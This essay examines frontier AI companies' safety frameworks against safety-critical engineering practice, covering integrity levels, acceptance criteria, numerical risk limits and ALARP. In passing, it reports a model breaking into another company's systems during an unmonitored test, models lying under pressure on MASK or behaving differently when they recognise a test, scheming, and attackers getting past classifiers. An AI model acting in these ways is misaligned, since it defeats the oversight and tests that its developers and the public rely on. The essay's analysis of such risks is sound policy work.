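Ten successes in ten earlier projects give an estimated 11/12 probability of success, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the new product misses its target. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the new project is just like the old ones and that somebody has confirmed the earlier successes.

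Nearly two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what compliance proves. Experts differed on whether a developer who followed every practice recommended for SIL 3 could justifiably claim a SIL 3 failure rate. There was little hard evidence that the practices improved the chances of success. Developers did not record how often properties they had "proved" mathematically turned out to be false.

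Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respected opposed using probabilities for design faults. They thought the numbers were a waste of effort and encouraged self-delusion, and they wanted better development practices without a failure rate attached. Others used Littlewood and Strigini's argument to defend the aviation standard. They reasoned that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, the standard is right not to demand it.

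Littlewood and Strigini replied that the two groups disagree about which practices make accidents rarer, and that this is a question about probability. They also argued that good practice is evidence that a program has no faults at all, rather than evidence that it has a low failure rate. This matters for an acceptance criterion because a regulator who is 90% sure that a program is perfect still knows nothing about how often it would fail if it does have faults.

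Ladkin (2005) favoured giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, warned that where software reliability can be measured, a developer who only follows a standard may overlook a way to reduce risk, which matters under the duty to make risk as low as reasonably practicable. The two positions are compatible. At SIL 1 or SIL 2, a developer can often test a rarely used function directly and has little excuse for relying on the development method alone. The dispute is about the strictest levels, where the method provides most of the evidence.

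Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, analysts could not assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, however carefully it had been written. If the plant needed more protection, separate equipment had to supply it. Pressure for stricter claims has nevertheless continued. The protection system at Sizewell B was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands, and by 2011 the requirement for a proposed new British reactor was one in a billion.

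### What an integrity level assumes

Some researchers see a parallel between SILs and the levels in AI companies' frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) suggest that the AI industry could develop similar standards for individual hazards, although they acknowledge "long-standing reservations about SILs". The parallel is incomplete because engineers calculate a SIL from a risk limit and a demand rate, whereas an AI company's levels usually start from what a model can do. The calculation also assumes a defined function, a known demand rate and no adversary.

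A general-purpose AI model lacks the kind of defined function that a shutdown system has. The shutdown system has one job, and its designer can write down in advance what counts as doing it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, points out that in machine learning the choice of training data replaces a written specification. Testers therefore have no individual requirements to check the model's behaviour against. Developers also can't treat each risk separately, because training data added to reduce one risk may affect how the model handles another.

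The same report sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I under existing safety standards, and Class II with additional methods. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces risk enough. Deep learning models, which include today's chatbots, are likely to fall into Class II or III. BSI's draft of the general requirements for the next edition of IEC 61508 covers Class II only together with a separate specification for AI, and mentions Class III only in connection with the hardware that runs it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

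A safeguard can have a clearer function than the model it protects. A classifier that screens requests for help with biological weapons has a single function, though somebody must still define which requests it should block.

The demand rate is harder to estimate. An AI company can count the requests its model receives, but it does not know how many come from people who are able and willing to cause a disaster. The rate may also depend on how strong the safeguard is, because people who find a way past a classifier can share the method, and others will then try it. A weak relief valve, by contrast, does not make the pressure rise more often.

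The assumption that there is no adversary fails most clearly. The draft of IEC 61508 requires developers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but leaves the requirements for preventing them to other standards. A measured failure rate is an average over the inputs a system meets in normal use, and it is informative only if the test inputs resemble those. An attacker looks for the inputs on which the system fails. A classifier that misses 1 harmful request in 1,000 has a failure rate that would qualify a shutdown system for SIL 2, but an attacker who can make 3,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one past it.

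## Finding the untestable words in AI companies' frameworks

An auditor can judge how testable a framework is by checking each promise for the six parts of an acceptance criterion. In the newest frameworks, most promises include a danger and a process for deciding about it, but leave out the limit and how sure the company must be of meeting it. A few have had numerical limits, which are much easier to check but may have no known connection to the risk of a disaster.

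### The current texts

Companies revise their frameworks often, so an audit starts with finding the current version. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, which replaced version 3.0 in April. xAI has published two recent frameworks with the same title. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) contains numerical limits, and *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June.

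OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. The company said most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement by early December 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, mentions a framework for training runs that the company was still developing.

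OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy laws in California and the European Union. It covers disasters that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework concerns the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An auditor therefore has to note which document a promise comes from before checking whether OpenAI kept it.

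### Auditing one sentence

For example, Google DeepMind's main promise about releasing a dangerous model says that the company considers its safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests that the increase in the likelihood of harm from a proposed release "has been reduced to an acceptable level".

The quantity is clearly how much more likely harm becomes because Google releases the model. The limit is missing, because "acceptable" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. Google describes some of the conditions, such as the size of the release and what other public models can already do, but not how much weight each should have. For the procedure, Google DeepMind lists automated tests, attempts by testers to break the safeguards and, for its most serious thresholds, a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. It does not specify how many tests or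 attempts are enough. The phrase "the evidence suggests" gives no level of confidence. The release also needs approval from "the appropriate governance function", but an outsider cannot tell who that is.

To check the promise, an outsider would need Google's limit and its estimate of the remaining risk. Google may well have both, but the published text doesn't show whether it does. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", so it may instead be relying on experts who never wrote down a number.

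The auditor should also check the verbs. In December 2025, xAI wrote that it "utilizes" public benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, to measure safety. Six months later, it wrote that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks". xAI could have broken the first statement by stopping the tests, but it complies with the second whether or not it runs them.

The table below applies the same audit to seven commitments. "Partly" means the company addresses the part but leaves out something an outsider would need.

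| Commitment | Quantity | Limit | Conditions | Procedure and sample | Confidence | Decision and decider | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: people with basic training do not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | The increase that counts as significant, and estimates of the risk with and without the model |
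| Google DeepMind: added risk from a release is at "an acceptable level" | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | The limit and Google's estimate |
| OpenAI: "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber abilities until a safeguard standard exists | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | The systems a model must defeat, the standard, and the date OpenAI adopted it |
| xAI, 2025: model answers "less than 1 out of 20" restricted queries | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | The queries, how hard testers tried to get around refusals, and the result |
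| xAI, 2025: dishonesty rate "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | The model and settings tested, and the result |
| xAI, 2026: risks "remain within acceptable levels" | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | A limit, a named test and the result |
| Anthropic: a Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Partly | The publication dates |

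The first row is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee. The last row is the easiest to check, but it concerns the date of a report. None of the commitments about danger includes a level of confidence.

### Six kinds of gap

The most visible gap is undefined words of degree, such as "significantly" or "meaningful". OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity requires a model to exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI decided that Astra had crossed it after tests that included one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the consequences could have argued that two systems are not "many". Listing the systems and specifying how many a model has to defeat would prevent that argument. Similarly, Google's thresholds depend on the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm,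 but its glossary defines neither.

A word like "more" also needs a baseline. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for people with basic training has no stated baseline. If testers compare each new model with the best tools already available, a series of small improvements could add up to a large increase in risk without any one model appearing to help much.

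Some commitments have no published test. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but the framework does not list them. The final decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Using judgment is sensible when a test is faulty, but it also lets a company explain away a result it dislikes. An auditor inside OpenAI could compare the result with the threshold and ask for the reasons for any departure. A member of the public can do so only if OpenAI publishes both the result and the threshold.

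A missing confidence level is harder to notice, because a commitment can look complete without one. Suppose xAI's benchmark had 100 restricted queries and a model's true answer rate was 6%, just over the limit. The model would still pass more than a quarter of the time, by answering four or fewer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, makes a similar complaint. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance.

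Companies sometimes deal with uncertainty by choosing what to assume when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* used this reasoning in its first warning about Astra. In February 2026, Anthropic faced the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It decided that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Acting on doubt is safer than waiting for proof, but outsiders still need to know how much doubt is enough for a company to act.

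A framework may lack a clear standard for safeguards even when its threshold is fairly clear. To protect a model's weights from theft, Google recommends security levels based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. However, Google has adopted RAND's goals without RAND's list of concrete measures, and a model can also pass if Google judges its security adequate on other grounds. Anthropic has a more testable standard for one safeguard, promising classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers". A tester with access to both versions could try the same attacks on each and count how many succeed.

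The last gap is a missing consequence. OpenAI has the firmest wording of the four companies on this, because it promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. By then, according to Constantin, OpenAI had put its largest training run on hold, in addition to its two-week pause. It is unclear whether these partial measures amount to halting "further development". OpenAI described the safeguards it required for Astra when it confirmed the model's rating on 1 September, but an outsider would also need to know when it had settled on them, because that is when the duty to halt ended.

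### A number that outsiders can check

The clearest numerical limits come from xAI's framework of December 2025. For a model to be released, xAI required it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The questions came from an internal benchmark that the company developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. xAI also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

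The first limit happens to match the 5% allowed for the chemical tank's automatic shutdown, but the engineer derived that figure from a risk limit. xAI gives no such derivation. To produce one, it would have to estimate how many people with dangerous intentions ask its models for help, how useful one answer would be to them, and how many would then succeed. Without those estimates, nobody can tell whether 1 in 20 is too strict or too lax. It also matters which questions the model answers, because it could refuse 19 simple ones and answer the one that solves the hardest step in making a weapon.

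The limit on dishonesty has an even weaker connection to risk. xAI uses it to address loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. A model that lies in 49% of the pressured cases would pass. xAI does not explain why 49% is safe, or how lying on this test relates to a model evading control. It does acknowledge that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

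Even so, a critic could catch xAI departing from its own rule only because the company had published numerical limits. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier framework with the same two limits, reports that xAI dismissed concerns about the MASK result of its Grok Code Fast 1 model because the model was meant for programming, not as a general assistant. The rule had no exception for programming models. The critique also objects, fairly, that xAI did not report whether it had met the limit on restricted questions, and that meeting either limit "provides little evidence of safety".

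The section on accepting risk in xAI's June 2026 framework contains no numerical limits. xAI now promises to consider the scale and probability of harm, review "risk tiers" and add safety margins. Two sentences of this passage match OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework word for word, but unlike OpenAI's document, xAI's section doesn't describe its tiers. The new text covers more types of risk and commits xAI to estimating the probability and severity of each. That could eventually produce a better limit than 1 in 20, but until xAI publishes one, outsiders have less to check than before.

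### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic has also moved away from fixed numbers and has explained why in more detail. The first version of its policy, in 2023, required tests every three months. It also called for a sixfold safety buffer between the tested model and the next threshold, and for spending 1% of computing power on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability.

These rules were specific enough for Anthropic to find its own lapses. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company had also replaced the specified autonomy tests without first updating the policy, although one reading of the rules required that update. It judged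 that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk.

The new version of the policy, published at the same time, extended the interval to six months and replaced the buffer with informal estimates. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement that the company make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Anthropic argued that the three-month schedule had forced its teams to rush, that nobody could yet predict the right buffer, and that fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise false alarms. These are good reasons to change a poor test but weaker reasons to have no fixed test, because the company could publish a new one whenever the old one becomes outdated.

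Version 3, in February 2026, went further and separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Earlier versions had committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic had also found the lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and Version 3 replaced them with its request for strong arguments.

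In return, Anthropic introduced two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out goals for improving its protections, and the company grades its own progress in public. It calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and "not hard commitments". By April it had reported meeting two: launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. A more measurable plan is for Anthropic's own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public reward programme combined. An auditor could count each group's discoveries, but the company would first have to choose a period and decide how to compare serious flaws with minor ones.

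Risk Reports describe the danger from all of Anthropic's released models and some internal ones, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. It also has to report any changes to its protections since the previous report and any roadmap goals it missed.

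The main objection to version 3 is that Anthropic gave up its most demanding promise before having to keep it. By its own account, the company had not yet faced a situation in which it would have to pause while others went ahead, so nobody will learn whether it would have paused. The remaining commitments are easiest to check where they concern paperwork, and a company that sets and grades its own goals has an incentive to choose ones it can meet.

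In Anthropic's defence, a promise the company no longer expected to keep would have misled anyone who relied on it. A Risk Report can also give the public more information than a statement that a model is below a threshold, particularly when the threshold is vague. The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

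Both sides have a point, but the trade made it harder to show that Anthropic has broken a commitment. For example, the policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic said that its research as a whole had met the threshold but its newest released model had not, so it is unclear whether the requirement applies. Anthropic had already revised the definition in April and July, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

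### What the scorecards measure

Several organisations have compared the frameworks systematically. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria based on practices in older safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and who is responsible for this work. The median score was 18%. In the first version of the study, scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework combining every company's best practices would have scored 52%. A later revision raised the combined score to 54%.

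One of the most widespread weaknesses was that the companies generally failed to state their risk tolerance as a number. For example, OpenAI's definition of severe harm specifies thousands of deaths or grave injuries, but not the yearly probability of such a disaster that OpenAI would tolerate. Britain's limit for major industrial sites specifies both the number of deaths, 50, and the maximum frequency, once in 5,000 years.

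Stelling and colleagues also found that companies generally failed to specify the abilities at which they would pause development. This seems to conflict with METR, which looked at the same number of frameworks and found that eight include conditions for halting development. The two reviews probably applied different standards. METR recorded which elements the frameworks have in common, whereas SaferAI judged how well each company had worked them out. OpenAI's promise to halt at a Critical level would count as a condition in METR's review, but could still lose marks in SaferAI's because "many" systems is imprecise.

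Such comparisons go out of date quickly. The list METR used in December 2025 includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 of Google's and an earlier xAI framework. The companies have since replaced all three. In a new assessment, Anthropic might get more credit for its Risk Reports and less for its commitments to pause.

A document's score may not reflect how a company behaves. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists monitoring among the possible safeguards against a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Yet Constantin reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into another company's systems during a test, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Someone scoring the document could not have known this. OpenAI then improved its practice without a new framework, by checking every token (a word or piece of a word) that its most capable models process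 in training. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, which is a more testable target than most of those in the framework. The checking takes about 20% more computing power.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers more than the frameworks, including companies' technical research and openness. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, weeks after the numerical limits disappeared from its framework. The index comes closer to measuring practice, but it still relies heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so a secretive company with good protections could score badly.

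Document scores are more useful as a measure of what outsiders can hold a company to. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have scored well for its fixed schedule and numerical buffer. The company did not fully keep to either, but people know this because the policy specified both.

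## Choosing a risk limit for AI

An engineer can work out how reliable a tank's automatic shutdown must be because somebody has already decided how often the tank may burst. The leading AI frameworks contain no equivalent risk limit. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest a possible form for one: the chance that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. Anyone setting those numbers first has to choose which harm to count, over what activity and period, and against what baseline.

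### Which harm counts

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The definition sets no probability threshold, so a developer that estimated the chance at 1 in 10,000 a year could argue that the risk is too remote to be material, and a regulator could argue that it is material.

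The table compares this definition with three others. Only the British definition, which HSE wrote for industrial sites, specifies both the size of a disaster and a yearly frequency.

| Standard | Harm | Highest acceptable probability | Applies to | What it leaves unset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | None | A developer's frontier models | Probability, period, baseline |
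| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None | OpenAI's models | Probability, period |
| EU code of practice | Large-scale harm, such as from weapons or cyberattacks | Each developer defines its own measurable tiers | One model | Size of the harm, the limit, how to estimate the risk |
| UK criterion for major industrial sites | 50 or more deaths in one accident | 1 in 5,000 a year | One site | The total across all sites |

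The harm threshold determines which disasters the limit covers. An attack that killed 400 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but not under OpenAI's definition. Defining the threshold in both deaths and money also implies an exchange rate between them. If SB 53's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion are equally serious, each death counts for $20 million, several times the £2 million that British officials use as the value of preventing a death when they assess safety measures. OpenAI's figures imply closer to $100 million per death.

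The EU code requires measurable tiers, which makes it look stricter than SB 53, but developers define those tiers by what a model can do, and adding estimates of risk is optional. A company could therefore comply with a tier based on a test score without ever stating the chance of disaster at that tier. The code also calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on what they are.

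A limit could instead apply to an event that comes before the deaths, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues expect the likelihood of such events to be easier to estimate, but the acceptable level is harder to choose. A regulator would have to estimate how many people a group with such a weapon would probably kill, so much of the uncertainty would remain.

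### One model, one developer or the whole industry

Suppose a regulator applied the British criterion to each AI developer as if it were an industrial site. METR counted twelve developers with frameworks in December 2025. If each of them used up its full allowance, the yearly rate of disasters would be:

12 × 1/5,000 = 1/417

Even with every developer within its limit, the chance of at least one disaster over ten years would be about 2.4%. If the limit applied to each model instead, and each developer had five models in use, all within the limit, the rate would be 1 in 83 a year and the ten-year chance about 11%.

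Britain has many industrial sites too, so its total also exceeds 1 in 5,000. But a chemical plant endangers its neighbours, and few people live beside several plants. Someone planning an attack can use any developer's model against people anywhere, so everyone is exposed to the combined risk from all developers. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues think an AI limit may need to cover harm anywhere in the world. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, count people within 1 mile of a plant for one safety goal and within 50 miles for the other.

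A regulator could set a total risk limit for the industry and divide it among developers. With a total of 1 in 5,000 and twelve developers, each would get a limit of 1 in 60,000. If a thirteenth developer arrived, the regulator would have to lower everyone's limit or raise the total. Aviation regulators face a similar problem within a single aircraft and avoid it by assuming about 100 dangerous failure conditions.

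Limits for separate types of risk also add up. American rocket launches used to have three limits of 30 in a million each, for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 the FAA replaced them with one combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three. If an AI developer sets separate limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the total risk it allows is likewise the sum of the three limits.

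The period that a risk limit covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months because it fits the business cycle, but they note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. A model released in January could therefore contribute to an attack that happens after the year for which the developer estimated its risk. One solution is to count all of a model's future risk in the year of its release, although forecasts that far ahead are even less reliable.

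### How low to set it

Regulators have chosen acceptable risk levels by looking at the risks people already take, copying another industry, or comparing costs with benefits. Most have copied another industry, so one in a million a year is a common limit on an individual's risk of death in many industries.

Existing risk limits offer much less guidance for disasters that kill many people. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people varied by a factor of 100,000, from 1 in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

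The limits differ partly because regulators disagree about how much worse one large accident is than several small ones. The Dutch limit for nuclear plants is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people, and it falls with the square of the number of deaths. For 50 deaths the limit is 1 in 2.5 million, which is 500 times stricter than the British criterion for industrial sites. For 1,000 deaths it is 1 in a billion. A regulator borrowing a figure for AI could defend almost any number in this range.

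Comparing harms with benefits would be more principled. Maritime regulators took airline revenue as a measure of benefit, calculated how much benefit society should receive for each death it tolerates, and applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that the method would work for AI, because a developer's revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. Revenue also doesn't show who bears the risk. Much of the benefit of a flight goes to the people on board, whereas an AI-assisted attack could kill people who have never used the model.

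### The case for and against a number

A developer that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find the remaining risk tolerable. This is a strong argument for setting a numerical limit before estimating the risk, because the developer then cannot decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards for Astra "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, and a published limit would have let outsiders ask whether the risk estimate supported that conclusion.

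A numerical limit also helps a company compare different dangers. If separate teams set its capability thresholds, the company might tolerate at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of a biological disaster but a 1 in 1,000 chance of an equally deadly cyberattack. By expressing both risks in expected deaths, it would see that it should shift effort from biological risk to cyber risk. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates alone would reveal this, without a limit, but a limit obliges the company to act on what it learns. A limit also leaves the choice of safeguards open, so the rule need not change when better safeguards are invented.

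The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, so analysts depend on risk models and expert opinion. The information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, add that the methods used for reactors assume that analysts can identify most failures in advance. Analysts cannot do that for a general-purpose model used in open-ended settings.

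Suppose a developer estimates its yearly risk at 1 in 50,000 but could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. The true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5 million. A limit of 1 in 5,000 falls inside that range, so the developer can't tell whether it meets the limit, even though its estimate is only a tenth of it. Opponents of numerical limits call this false precision.

A company can also take advantage of the uncertainty. If an attack has five steps, and an attacker who has completed the earlier ones has a 70% chance of completing each, about 17% of attempts succeed. If the analyst instead estimates 50% for each step, these modest-looking changes together cut the estimated success rate to 3%. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step, so that none of them can steer the final figure, and having regulators check the result.

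A company that releases a model has accepted some chance of disaster, even if it hasn't put a number on it. If the company publishes its limit, people who think it too high can object without understanding the risk estimate. That may be one reason companies are reluctant to publish limits, since few would want to announce how many deaths they are prepared to risk.

Estimating each risk as a band and recording the assumptions behind it would address some of the objections. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that does this. A regulator could then allow a release if the whole band were below the limit and prohibit it if the whole band were above. If the band included the limit, the developer would need better evidence or stronger safeguards before release. This rule would give the developer, which is usually in the best position to reduce uncertainty, a reason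 to do so, but also a reason to report a band narrower than the evidence supports.

Koessler and colleagues do not think risk estimates are good enough yet to make risk limits a strict rule. They recommend using the limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on those thresholds. A company that exceeded a risk limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, rather than stop automatically. This is a reasonable use of weak estimates, provided the company publishes the limit. If the limit is private and only one consideration among several, outsiders can check very little.

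### Risk beyond what others already cause

Criminals attacked computer networks before chatbots existed, so a developer should not have to answer for every cyberattack. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other people, tools and models already cause. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, and total risk where AI creates a new one, such as a system that escapes human control. They would state the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

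The argument for using marginal risk is that withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available. The public would lose the benefits, and attackers would use the other model. This is persuasive for a single release, but it can fail badly over many releases if developers compare each new model with the ones already on the market.

Suppose the yearly chance of a certain disaster starts at 100 in 100,000, a regulator allows each release to add up to 10 in 100,000, and every new model adds 9.

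| Release | Added to the risk from existing models | Added since the start | Total yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 100 in 100,000 |
| 1st | 9 | 9 | 109 in 100,000 |
| 2nd | 9 | 18 | 118 in 100,000 |
| 10th | 9 | 90 | 190 in 100,000 |
| 36th | 9 | 324 | 424 in 100,000 |

All 36 models pass, but the risk more than quadruples. Twelve developers would release that many models in a year if each released three. If the baseline had been fixed at the start, the second model would have failed.

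Limits on marginal risk have a further problem when developers take competitors' expected releases into account. Suppose two developers are about to release equally capable models, either of which would double the chance of a disaster. Once one model is available, releasing the other adds no risk. If each developer assumes that its competitor will go ahead, each can correctly calculate that its own marginal risk is zero. Both can then release, doubling the risk, without either exceeding its limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expect others to.

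For biological weapons, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use fixed baselines, so a tester can see small increases add up. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can already do when judging a release, which could reintroduce a moving baseline.

A fixed baseline is unfair to a small company whose model is weaker than a dozen public ones, because the model would fail the test while adding almost no danger. Regulators could address this by setting two limits, one on what each release adds to the current risk and another on the total added since a fixed date. But no single developer controls the total, so somebody with authority over all developers would have to track it and decide who must stop when it reaches the limit.

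### Reducing risk as far as is reasonable

A risk limit would give a developer no reason to reduce risk further once the developer had met it. In British workplaces, the duty to make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) provides that reason, and Feakins and colleagues argue for applying the same duty to frontier AI.

The duty normally starts from good practice, but Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no settled standards that developers could derive their safety requirements from. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most standards for managing AI risks were designed for systems that do one job.

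The nearest substitute is what the leading developers already do. This could serve as a minimum, so that a company without the classifiers its competitors use would have to explain why. New results would raise the minimum over time. For example, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a training method reduced scheming (a model secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. If the method is affordable, a developer should need a good reason not to use it.

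Common practice is weak evidence of safety, though. HSE trusts good practice because of long experience with the hazards, and AI developers have no comparable experience with disasters. And if good practice means whatever the companies do, they can lower the standard by all doing less.

Where there is no good practice, the developer would have to weigh costs against risks. This comparison breaks down when the harm could be human extinction because, as Feakins and colleagues observe, the severity would then appear to be infinite, however small the chance. They suggest that ALARP eases the difficulty because it lets a developer go ahead once further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth, but that worth depends on the same severity. If the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate, and the developer can never stop adding precautions.

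Counting only people alive today gives a finite answer. At £2 million per death prevented, saving 8 billion people is worth £16,000 trillion. A safeguard that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth £16 billion, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer would have to pay up to £160 billion for it. If the reduction were one in a billion, the limit would be £160 million. The developer would therefore have to buy a £1 billion safeguard under the first estimate but not the second, and no available test could show which estimate is right. Counting future generations would raise both limits enormously.

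ALARP also fails to prohibit anything by itself. Imagine a model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of contributing to a disaster that kills 10,000 people. The only remaining safeguard would halve that chance and cost £500 million a year. It would prevent:

(1/1,000 − 1/2,000) × 10,000 deaths = 5 expected deaths a year

If preventing a death is valued at £2 million and the disproportion factor is 10, the developer must spend up to £100 million on the safeguard. The safeguard costs £500 million, so the developer may release the model without it. The remaining risk is five times the frequency that Britain tolerates for an industrial accident with 50 deaths, and this disaster would kill 10,000 people.

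The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets upper limits to rule out activities whose risk is too high, however much further precautions would cost. An upper limit is especially important for AI because the duty to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) requires the least of a developer when nobody has invented an affordable safeguard.

### Who should choose

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limit, since the public bears much of the risk and companies have an incentive to set it too high. Regulators would need considerable expertise to check the companies' estimates. Choosing the limit depends less on technical knowledge, because it means deciding how much risk people should accept in return for the benefits of AI.

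The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, and listed first the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. It concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers and industry. Britain has no law specifically on frontier AI safety, and its AI Security Institute, which tests models, is not a regulator and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation.

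The committee also raised the possibility of a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Such a duty would need a definition of acceptable risk, because the only certain way to prevent all harm from a model is not to build it. If Parliament did not provide one, the courts would have to work one out case by case, as they did for ALARP.

Twelve days after the committee's report, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for AI: human control, transparency, independent verification and maximising the benefits. The transcript published by the committee's chair, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), contains no limit on risk. Burnham wants independent experts to check whether developers are managing risks "effectively". Without an agreed limit, those experts would have to decide for themselves what counts as effective.

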